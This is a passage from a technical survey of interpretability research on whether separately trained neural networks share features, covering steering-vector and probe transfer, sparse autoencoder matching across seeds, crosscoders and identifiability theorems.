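McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another run, but applied them only unrotated. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, lists better steering after rotation as a prediction. In Pythia-70m, three unrotated vectors changed other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed their own run's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the changes were measured with KL divergence, which gives the size of a change but not its direction.

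Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested steering vectors rotated from one model into another from a different family. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a rotation from one model's directions to the other's on 6,000 words, then used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words.

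They judged each carried vector by its effects on words other than its target, since pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across 2,499 other words, they compared the changes caused by the carried vector with those caused by the receiving model's own vector for the target word. They also carried words into an image generator, SDXL, and into image classifiers trained without text. The last column of the table gives the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

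| Transfer | Rotation | Best linear map | Rotation fitted on shuffled pairs | Own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models, middle layers (rank correlation of side effects) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.00 or below | Reference |
| Between language models, late layers (same measure) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.00 or below | Reference |
| Language model to image classifier (rise in log-odds) | 3.10 | 3.68 | 0.06 | 13.5 |
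| Image classifier to language model (rise in log-odds) | 3.11 | 3.66 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Language model to SDXL (images showing the new object) | 55% | 66% | At most 0.2% | 89% |

These controls are much better than McCann's. The test words were not used to fit the rotation, and a rotation fitted on mismatched words had almost no effect. The mismatched fit still reached a Procrustes similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.77 for the correct pairs. This confirms that a similarity score alone would have been a poor test.

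The results between language models are good evidence that different models arrange words in similar ways, up to a rotation. But they cover only directions for words, and every language model has a direction for each word in its vocabulary by construction. A feature that no single word names might not transfer. Some of the agreement also comes from the final word-scoring matrices, since a linear map between those matrices alone reached 0.68.

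Transfer between language models and image classifiers is weaker, with 20% to 23% of the effect of the model's own vector. About two-thirds of the rise in a class's score also appeared in related classes. The carried vector raised the intended class above all related classes in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. So the rotation maps vectors to roughly the right region of meaning more reliably than to the individual concept.

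### Reading a concept and changing it

General linear maps can also stretch directions, and then steering vectors and probes have to be converted differently. Suppose model B's first coordinate is always ten times model A's, and their second coordinates are equal. A steering vector (1, 1) in A must become (10, 1) in B to produce the same displacement. But a probe that adds A's two coordinates must become (0.1, 1), because it has to divide B's first coordinate by ten. If M maps activations from A to B and N maps them back, a steering vector v becomes Mv and a probe w becomes Nᵀw. For a rotation, N is Mᵀ, so M converts both.

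Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted linear maps between the models on 12,800 passages of ordinary Wikipedia text, then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment, giving 12 combinations of concept and ordered model pair. They measured a probe's accuracy by how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations.

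Sadeghi and Becker warn that the two percentages measure different things. The target models' own probes were almost perfect, and a probe that accurate can separate the classes much less well while its ranking accuracy falls only slightly. When separation is measured directly, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it. The maps also predicted activations much less accurately on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on ordinary text, so poor maps may explain some of the loss in steering.

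A Procrustes rotation fitted on the same text carried probes about as well as the linear maps in 10 of the 12 combinations. In the other two, which carried sentiment probes into Gemma, the rotation kept 57% from Llama and 76% from Qwen, while the linear maps kept 86% and 91%. The rotation was not tested for steering.

An earlier paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), fitted linear maps, with an added constant, between models of different sizes. Vectors that change the language of a model's response transferred from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to a 9-billion-parameter one. Probes carried from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m nearly matched the larger model's own probes after retraining. SAEs did not transfer without additional training, a less favourable result than McCann's, although McCann compared models of the same size.

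### How much a rotation leaves out

For image networks, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Csiszárik and colleagues in which Procrustes aligned the later layers of convolutional networks from different seeds as accurately as a general linear map. For language models, how closely a rotation matches a linear map depends on what is being mapped. Sweeney's rotation between two Qwen models explained less than a third as much of the variance in the whole residual stream as a linear map did. Murphy and Brostow's rotation kept 92% of a linear map's performance on word directions.

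Differences in scale explain most of the remaining gap for words. When Murphy and Brostow adjusted each model's directions for their variances before and after rotating, the correlations rose to 0.84 in the middle layers and 0.77 in the late ones, almost as high as with the best linear map. Two models can therefore have closely matching directions with different strengths, which a rotation alone cannot reproduce.

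A carried direction that works may not be the one the target model normally uses. In two of Sadeghi and Becker's combinations, the sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, no closer than vectors computed from randomly relabelled reviews. The carried vectors still had 70% to 72% of the effect of Gemma's own. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of the length of Gemma's own vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and that the carried vectors avoid those directions. Researchers who want to show that two models share a feature therefore need to compare when it is active in each model, as well as what happens when they add it.

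## Matching dictionary features instead of neurons

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to compare networks whose features don't lie on matching axes. Researchers train one SAE on each network, then match the SAEs' dictionary features instead of the networks' neurons. If both SAEs found the features their networks use, the match wouldn't depend on how either network had rotated or superposed them. This nearly worked in the larger toy networks of Longon and colleagues. It works less well in real networks, largely because two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features.

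### How the matching works

Both networks process the same inputs, and each SAE converts its network's activations on each token into feature activations. Researchers correlate the activations of every feature in one dictionary with those of every feature in the other and select the most strongly correlated pairs. They compare activations rather than feature directions because the two networks have no common coordinates and may differ in their number of dimensions.

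Matching dictionary features is still permutation matching because, as Paulo and Belrose point out, the order of an SAE's entries is as arbitrary as that of hidden neurons. But the problem is much larger, since two layers of 512 neurons have about 262,000 correlations between them, while two dictionaries of 32,768 entries have more than a billion.

Sparse activations also make chance matches more likely. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire about three times in a text of 30,000 tokens. An unrelated entry that fires only once, on one of those three tokens, has a correlation of 0.58 with the feature if all the activations are equally strong.

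Within one transformer, the layers share a residual stream, so researchers can compare directions without running the model. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2025) introduced SAE Match in *Mechanistic Permutability* to pair features from different layers of Gemma 2. To account for differences in scale, the method folds each feature's activation threshold into its weights, then finds the pairing with the smallest squared distance between weights. They report that features persist over several layers. However, Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public collection for Gemma 2 started from the same random seed, so the matches probably depend partly on that shared seed.

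### Matches between separately trained models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained from different seeds. They matched each dictionary feature in one with the most correlated feature in the other, then did the same for neurons. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. The dictionaries had 4,096 entries and the layers only 512 neurons, so each feature had more possible matches, which may explain a little of the gap.

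They also checked whether matched features had the same effect on predictions. In a one-layer model, each feature directly raises or lowers the score of every next token by a fixed weight. Two features for Arabic script had activations that correlated at 0.91, but their weights correlated at only 0.23. Another pair fired on an abbreviated journal name in citations and predicted the full stop that follows it. Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their weights correlated negatively. Only the full stop had a large weight in both models, and the other weights were mostly noise on tokens that were already unlikely. When they counted only the weight of the token that actually came next, features with similar activations generally had similar effects.

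Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models of different sizes and generations. They paired each feature with the most correlated feature in the other model, then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, had no keyword in common among their top tokens, or shared a feature with another pair. About 20% of pairs typically remained. They then tested whether the decoder directions of these features were arranged similarly in both models.

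For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the arrangements scored 0.70 on SVCCA, a measure that looks for correlated weighted sums of coordinates, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the features. On a measure that compares the distances between features, the arrangements scored 0.195 and the random pairings 0.0004. These differences are large, so the surviving features do have related arrangements in the two models. But the scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, and the keyword filter favours features that respond to particular words. Closely matched activations also did not guarantee a similar arrangement, since one set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 scored only 0.03 on SVCCA.

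*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative baseline. It matches SAEs from four language models of about a billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Because the models split text into tokens differently, it compares activations at points where all four had processed exactly the same text. The median correlation between matched features was about 0.44, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on a single model from different seeds. Even two identical networks would therefore score only about 0.77 by this method.

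### The same network with a different SAE seed

Paulo and Belrose measured this limit by training two SAEs with 32,768 entries on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the initial weights. Because both SAEs described the same activations, the researchers could match their directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they matched encoder directions and when they matched decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features qualified, and 30% did for SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B. Chance can't explain these matches, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given direction.

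Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature that appears in only one of two networks' dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the networks differ, since the other network's SAE may have missed it.

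Larger dictionaries usually agree less. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 entries and matched 93.3% of them on average. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features with 512 entries, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest of these SAEs also had twice as many active features per token, and Paulo and Belrose found that having more active features also lowers agreement.

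Longer training raises the share of features that match. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9 and found that 19.8% of features in SAEs with 16,384 entries matched after training on 200 million activations. When the same kind of SAE was trained repeatedly on only 12,288 activations, fewer than 0.01% matched. This makes it more likely that the close agreement between McCann's decoders, which also learned from very little text, came from shared starting weights.

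The type of SAE also affects how reproducible its features are. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2, then compared several designs. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs have a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do. In the table, "L1" SAEs penalize the sum of the activations, TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each entry.

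| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct activations least accurately. JumpReLU can match TopK's reconstruction with far fewer unstable features, so better reconstruction doesn't always require less stability. The share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs with 64 active features levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens of training.

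### Why some features don't recur

The unstable features matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

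Some of the instability arises because dictionary features can be rotated, just as neurons can. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues created 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different SAEs found the same plane but learned different directions within it, so one-to-one matching missed their agreement on the plane.

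In GPT-2, the unstable features of different SAEs also span similar subspaces. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic test, because the subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, and any two subspaces that large must overlap considerably. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a different pattern when they retrained transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer, on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B. The table shows how many features transcoders from two seeds shared, by a criterion similar to Paulo and Belrose's, and how many of those shared features closely matched a single neuron.

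| Transcoder entries | Shared features | Shared features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The shared fraction fell from about 30% to 2%, while the number of shared features levelled off near 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if each pole counts separately. In a transcoder with 262,000 entries, the encoder directions of features that didn't match a neuron still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions, so it is unsurprising that a new seed produced different features. In this layer, the most reproducible dictionary features are largely the neurons that the dictionary was meant to replace. This can't explain reproducibility in SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

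### Attempts to make dictionaries more consistent

The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that researchers should aim for consistent features instead of accepting that they vary with the random seed. It gives conditions under which two TopK SAEs trained on the same data are guaranteed to learn the same dictionary, up to the order and scale of its entries. The SAEs must reconstruct the data with minimal error, the data must cover enough combinations of features, and no two sparse lists may produce the same activation vector. On synthetic data, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for recovering the true features, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

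In GPT-2, however, TopK SAEs were less stable than L1 SAEs. The two results are compatible, because real activations need not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The TopK SAEs with 64 active features left about 11% of the variance unexplained. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that most SAEs allow only nonnegative activations, so a feature that can take either sign needs two opposite directions, and it is unclear whether the theory covers such dictionaries.

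A shared starting point can also make dictionaries look consistent. Archetypal SAEs tie their decoder directions to representative points in the data, a constraint meant to make them stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that on the image encoder DINOv2 this constraint lowered the mismatch between seeds from 0.433 to 0.243. But an ordinary TopK SAE that started from the same cluster centres each time reached 0.068. This kind of stability is poor evidence that the features are real, because two SAEs that start alike can stay alike even where the data don't determine which features they should learn.

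Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several independently initialized SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. This approach is sounder because the selected features had already appeared in SAEs with different starting weights.

### One dictionary for several networks

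Researchers can also train a single dictionary for both networks, so that its entries correspond from the start. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. It reads both networks' activations on the same token, turns them into one sparse list, and uses a separate decoder to rebuild each network's activation vector. Entry i therefore has a direction dᵢᴬ in network A and another, dᵢᴮ, in network B. The relative lengths of these directions,

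‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖),

show which network uses the entry. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that a value near 0 marks a feature as private to A, a value near 1 as private to B, and a value near ½ as shared.

The sparsity penalty can distort these labels. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), earlier work by Dumas, Minder and colleagues found that an L1 penalty can shrink a feature in one network or split a shared feature into separate entries. The original penalty multiplies each entry's activation by ‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in A and 0.5 in B, so its relative length in B should be 0.33. If the penalty has a weight of 1, rebuilding a feature of strength t at strength s gives a loss of (t − s)² + s, which is lowest at s = t − ½. The crosscoder then rebuilds the feature at 0.5 in A and 0 in B, and labels it private to A.

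Splitting can happen because the L1 penalty adds up the lengths for the two networks. One shared entry adds the same penalty as two private entries that fire on the same tokens, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. Many newer crosscoders therefore use BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries across a batch of tokens. Using one shared entry instead of two private ones then leaves room for another active entry.

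Crosscoders can make networks look more alike than they are. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) counted 18,940 features shared between a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one, and only 910 private to the mixture-of-experts model. It concludes that the standard training objective overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially. Private features can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things.

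One remedy reserves 10% of the dictionary entries for shared features and gives each of these features the same direction in both networks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used this method as a baseline. It suits a model and its fine-tuned copy, whose axes correspond, but not separate training runs, whose residual streams may differ by a rotation.

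*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan et al., 2025) gives each network its own encoder and decoder instead of using a joint encoder. At each training step, one randomly chosen encoder produces the sparse list, and every decoder has to rebuild its own network's activations from that list. In SharedSAE (Ognev et al.), all the networks together determine the active entries half of the time, and a single network determines them the other half, so that each network can later use the dictionary alone.

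Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Its entries had a median correlation of 0.785 between models, compared with about 0.44 for separate SAEs matched after training. But training the shared dictionary directly rewards this agreement, because the features read from each network must also reconstruct the other networks' activations. The correlation is slightly higher than the 0.77 between two SAEs on a single model, which suggests that the training objective accounts for some of the agreement, since different models are unlikely to share more features than a model shares with itself.

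The researchers also trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and attached the fourth by training only a new encoder and decoder. The median correlation was again 0.785. This is better evidence of shared features, because the fourth model had no influence on what the entries meant. But its encoder still learned to choose the same entries as the other models. Attaching a randomly initialized model in the same way would show how much of the agreement this training can produce by itself.

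### Controls for a claimed match

Random networks are an important control because SAEs can find plausible features in them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on randomly initialized Pythia models and, in many settings, got reconstruction and automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Stability across SAE seeds distinguishes trained from random models better. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a random GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed.

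A comparison between trained networks also needs two random networks with different seeds as a baseline. Even an untrained transformer gives each word its own starting vector, so SAEs on two such networks could both have an entry that fires on "the". Those entries would match almost perfectly, although neither network had learned anything. Features for single words can therefore inflate the match rate between trained networks.

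Researchers should choose the pairs on one set of inputs and score them on another, as in the rotation test for neurons. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) trained SAEs on 4,000 images and used another 500 to predict which matches would hold up. He then scored the matches on two new sets of 500 images, one after the other.

Li also tested matches by intervention. In the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, he removed one feature's contribution at a layer, separately removed the contribution of its match from an SAE trained with a different seed, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE had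 random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

The same comparison at the edited layer shows how demanding this test is. The relative squared difference between the two contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. At c = 0.7, the usual threshold for a shared feature, this is at least 0.51 even if the features fire on exactly the same tokens in the same proportions. A pair that only just counts as shared is therefore a poor substitute at that layer. High direction similarity is not enough either. If c is 1 and the sizes are equal, the pair still fails at the layer when ρ is below 0.875.

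Li's interventions all took place within one network. Researchers can also remove or strengthen matched features in two language models and compare the effects on predicted words. Ognev and colleagues found that the words promoted by the same dictionary entry overlapped far more between models than those promoted by mismatched entries. But scores for the entries' effects on output correlated at only 0.48 between models, and entries that detected particular tokens never worked for steering. Ognev and colleagues describe the functional agreement as partial.

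## What theory predicts that separate training runs will share

Matching experiments measure how much particular training runs have in common, but they can't show that the runs had to agree. Researchers who study identifiability ask how much two models' internal representations must have in common if the models give the same outputs for every input. The weights can differ, at least in the order of the hidden neurons, but activations are more constrained. A layer is identifiable up to a linear map if equal outputs force the two models' activations in that layer to be linear functions of each other. Identifiability up to a rotation or a permutation is a stronger property. Proofs of identifiability need the fewest assumptions for a network's last layer.

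### Equal outputs and the last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove the basic result for models that compute

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum covers all possible outputs y′. In a language model, x is the preceding text, f(x) is the vector that the final matrix reads, and g(y) is that matrix's vector for token y. Most image classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens.

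The theorem also requires the outputs to be diverse enough that the differences between the vectors g(y) span all M dimensions of f(x). This takes at least M + 1 outputs. The smallest GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens for 768 dimensions. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a 512-dimensional last layer has too few, because the differences between its ten vectors span at most nine dimensions, so at least 503 dimensions of f(x) have no effect on its outputs.

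The proof is short. In the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, the sum cancels, so

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. Choose M outputs y and put the differences g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences into L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input. If both matrices are invertible,

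f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x) = Af′(x),

with the same matrix A for every x.

In general, the outputs can't constrain A any further, because they depend on f and g only through their dot products, as with queries and keys. But a final RMSNorm layer can constrain it. If we absorb the gains into the final matrix, f(x) and f′(x) have the same fixed length for every input, so A must preserve the length of every f′(x). If those vectors are varied enough, only a rotation does this. The last layers of two such language models with identical outputs would therefore differ by a rotation, which need not be a permutation.

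*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and shows that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same outputs or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Linear probes also transfer between these models, since w·f(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x). But this holds for every direction w, including those nobody would call a feature, so the theorem relates the two spaces as wholes without identifying the features in either.

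Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Linear maps related the models' last layers much more closely than three earlier layers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, which differ in width and outputs, but the pattern is what one would expect if outputs mainly constrain the last layer.

### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never give exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models' last layers can be far from linearly related even when their outputs are almost equal, as measured by KL divergence.

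Suppose two classifiers give a photograph a 99.98% probability of showing a cat. One gives "dog" 0.019% and "truck" 0.001%, and the other swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence between their outputs is only about 0.0005. But the log ratio of "dog" to "truck" is 2.9 in one model and −2.9 in the other, and these log ratios determine f(x), as proved above.

The counterexample uses the same effect. Each class has a vector g(y) of length ρ, and f(x) points roughly towards the vector of the correct class. The second model uses the same layout but reassigns the classes, so neighbouring classes in one model are not neighbours in the other. Increasing ρ makes both models more confident without moving f(x). In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' f(x), which is 1 for linearly related representations,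 never rose above 0.001. If every input has a single correct label, both models can also get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.

Nielsen and colleagues found swapped clusters in real CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional last layers. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The test losses were 1.18 and 1.19, and the canonical correlation was 0.55. This illustrates the mechanism more than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions are also unusually few for ten classes. In nine dimensions, all ten clusters could be equally far apart, and swapping them would only rotate or reflect the layout. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so crowding could matter for them too. But text often has several plausible next tokens, so two good models must agree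 on more of the probabilities.

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compares models by their logits, the scores f(x)·g(y), so that unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. If two models' logits are close enough, their last layers must be nearly linearly related. KL divergence bounds the squared logit distance only when every probability is at least some τ, and the bound is then 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a τ of one in a billion and a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound allows a typical logit to differ by about 185 between the two models. This doesn't restrict the logits at all, because each model's logits span at most 21.

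Ordinary training has the same weakness, because it minimizes a loss that equals a KL divergence plus a constant. In one experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to imitate a CIFAR-100 classifier. Networks that matched its probabilities by KL divergence had a canonical correlation of 0.52 with it, and those that matched its logits reached about 0.77. The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 48% and 49%.

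### Earlier layers

Equal outputs constrain earlier layers much less. Suppose one model stores a quantity as x in a middle layer, while another stores it as x³ and takes the cube root later. The outputs are the same, but no linear map relates the two layers.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by assuming that later layers barely distort distances. If later layers preserved distances exactly, any two inputs would be as far apart in the middle layer as in the output. Two models with the same outputs would then have the same distances in the middle layer, so their middle layers would differ only by a rotation and a shift. The paper's theorem shows that if later layers stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the mismatch after the best rotation and shift is at most proportional to √(2L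 + L²).

A language model is unlikely to meet this condition, because two texts can name different people and still lead to the same next-token probabilities. If the middle layer represents the difference, the later layers have to shrink the distance between the two representations to almost nothing. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but say that several common training techniques push networks towards it. In their own autoencoders, the activation function multiplied negative values by α, which limited the distortion across three decoder layers to a factor of 1/α³. This limit is 8 when α = 0.5, but an ordinary ReLU has α = 0 and therefore no limit.

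### Narrowing a linear map to a permutation

Reducing a linear map to a permutation requires a way to single out particular axes, and Nelson and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA) for this. They first whiten each model's activations, which reduces the linear map to a rotation. ICA then searches for the axes along which the values look least Gaussian. For example, two independent, uniformly distributed features each have a kurtosis of 1.8. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises it to 2.4, closer to the Gaussian value of 3, so ICA can find the original axes, up to their order and signs. ICA could not find them if the features were Gaussian, because every rotation would look the same.

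Two runs can share these axes even if the features aren't independent, as long as one set of axes is less Gaussian than all others. Independence matters for the further claim that the axes are the true factors behind the data. The table shows how well several maps aligned two training runs, measured as the average distance remaining after alignment divided by the diameter of the set of activations.

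| Map between runs | Pythia-160M | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| ICA | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Rotation | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Any linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

For Pythia, ICA closed only a quarter of the gap between a permutation and a rotation. Even the best linear map had 60% as much error as the permutation, although the researchers describe the linear alignment of such language models as excellent. ICA also can't separate features in superposition, because it finds no more axes than there are dimensions.

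Sparsity can identify individual features under the recovery conditions described earlier. If f′(x) = Wz, where z is a sparse list of feature values, then by the theorem on last layers, f(x) = AWz with the same z. An invertible A maps different vectors to different vectors, so if z is the only sparse solution in one model, it is the only one in the other. The two models' features would then match one to one, even if their neurons did not. But A may shrink some directions severely, which would make z harder to recover in practice, and nobody knows whether the features of a real language model are sparse enough.

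### Hard tasks and individual neurons

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size has to solve it, so two networks that succeed should be more alike. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned this informal idea into theorems about individual neurons.

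The main theorem concerns two ReLU networks in which, at each of two adjacent layers, an invertible linear map plus a constant takes one network's neuron inputs to the other's. A neuron's output bends where its input crosses zero, and this bend appears in the next layer's inputs. An invertible linear map can't create or remove a bend, so both networks bend at the same places. For every neuron that causes a bend in one network, the other network has a neuron whose input is zero at the same places. Two linear functions with the same zeros are multiples of each other, so the neurons match one to one, up to scale.

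The theorem guarantees matching neurons only when the task requires nonlinearity. Copying two numbers doesn't, and the earlier networks that do it have neurons that don't match, even though their layers are linearly related at every stage. The bends in their ReLUs cancel, since ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) = x₁. If no network of that design can reach a given loss with fewer than m neurons in a layer whose bends don't cancel, then at least m of the layer's d neurons must match.

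Nobody has measured m for a realistic network. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high and suggest estimating it by removing neurons or retraining narrower networks. The ablations by Nandan and colleagues suggest a low value instead. If a small GPT-2 needs only its universal neurons, m/d averages at most about 6%, and the theorem guarantees no more matches than the 4% to 6% that studies of that model found. The comparison is loose because GPT-2 uses a different activation function.

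The share of neurons guaranteed to have a match in another run also falls as a layer widens, if the task needs the same number of neurons. But Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers of separately trained networks were closer to linearly related when the networks were wider. Widening a network could therefore make its runs more alike up to a linear map without matching more of its neurons.

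A further theorem needs only a linear relation at the end of the network. If no layer has redundant neurons, the relation passes back through the network one layer at a time, and the neurons match throughout. Yamins and Nayebi prove that exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, but training doesn't sample weights uniformly, and they leave open whether it tends to produce the exceptions. The assumption about redundancy fails in some networks, such as the very wide ones in which Ito and colleagues found that most neurons barely respond to any input.

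Small errors can also grow when traced back through the layers. Suppose the mismatch can double at each of ten layers, and a layer has 512 neurons with inputs of variance 1. To guarantee that half of the neurons match with 90% accuracy, the mismatch at the network's output must be below about 0.0016, which is far smaller than the mismatch between separate training runs. For comparison, the layer's input vector has a typical length of 22.6.

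Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of AlexNet-like classifiers trained from different seeds. Linear maps between the networks' activations fit well before each nonlinearity, much worse after it, and well again before the next one. Yamins and Nayebi see the repeated recovery as a sign that the networks share the information the task needs. But the drop after the nonlinearity is evidence against a complete match between neurons, because if every neuron had a partner whose input was a positive multiple of its own, the ReLU outputs would be linearly related too.

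### The middle of a language model

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi prove under similar assumptions that MLP neurons and attention heads match across training runs. They compare heads by what they compute, not by their internal coordinates. They don't claim that residual stream coordinates match, because the stream can be rotated. The slight preference for native axes that de Varda and colleagues measured therefore needs another explanation, such as the optimizer.

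The transformer proof works backwards, subtracting each block's matched contributions from the residual stream to recover the stream before the block. LayerNorm can break this step because it ignores any number added equally to all coordinates. One model's stream can therefore contain an extra nonlinear term t in every coordinate without changing the block's normalized input. If that model's neuron has its sign flipped, it adds ReLU(−t), and the sum t + ReLU(−t) equals ReLU(t), which is what the other model's neuron adds. The streams then agree exactly after the block, but no linear map relates them before it. This also requires exceptional weights, and RMSNorm prevents this particular construction because it doesn't subtract the mean.

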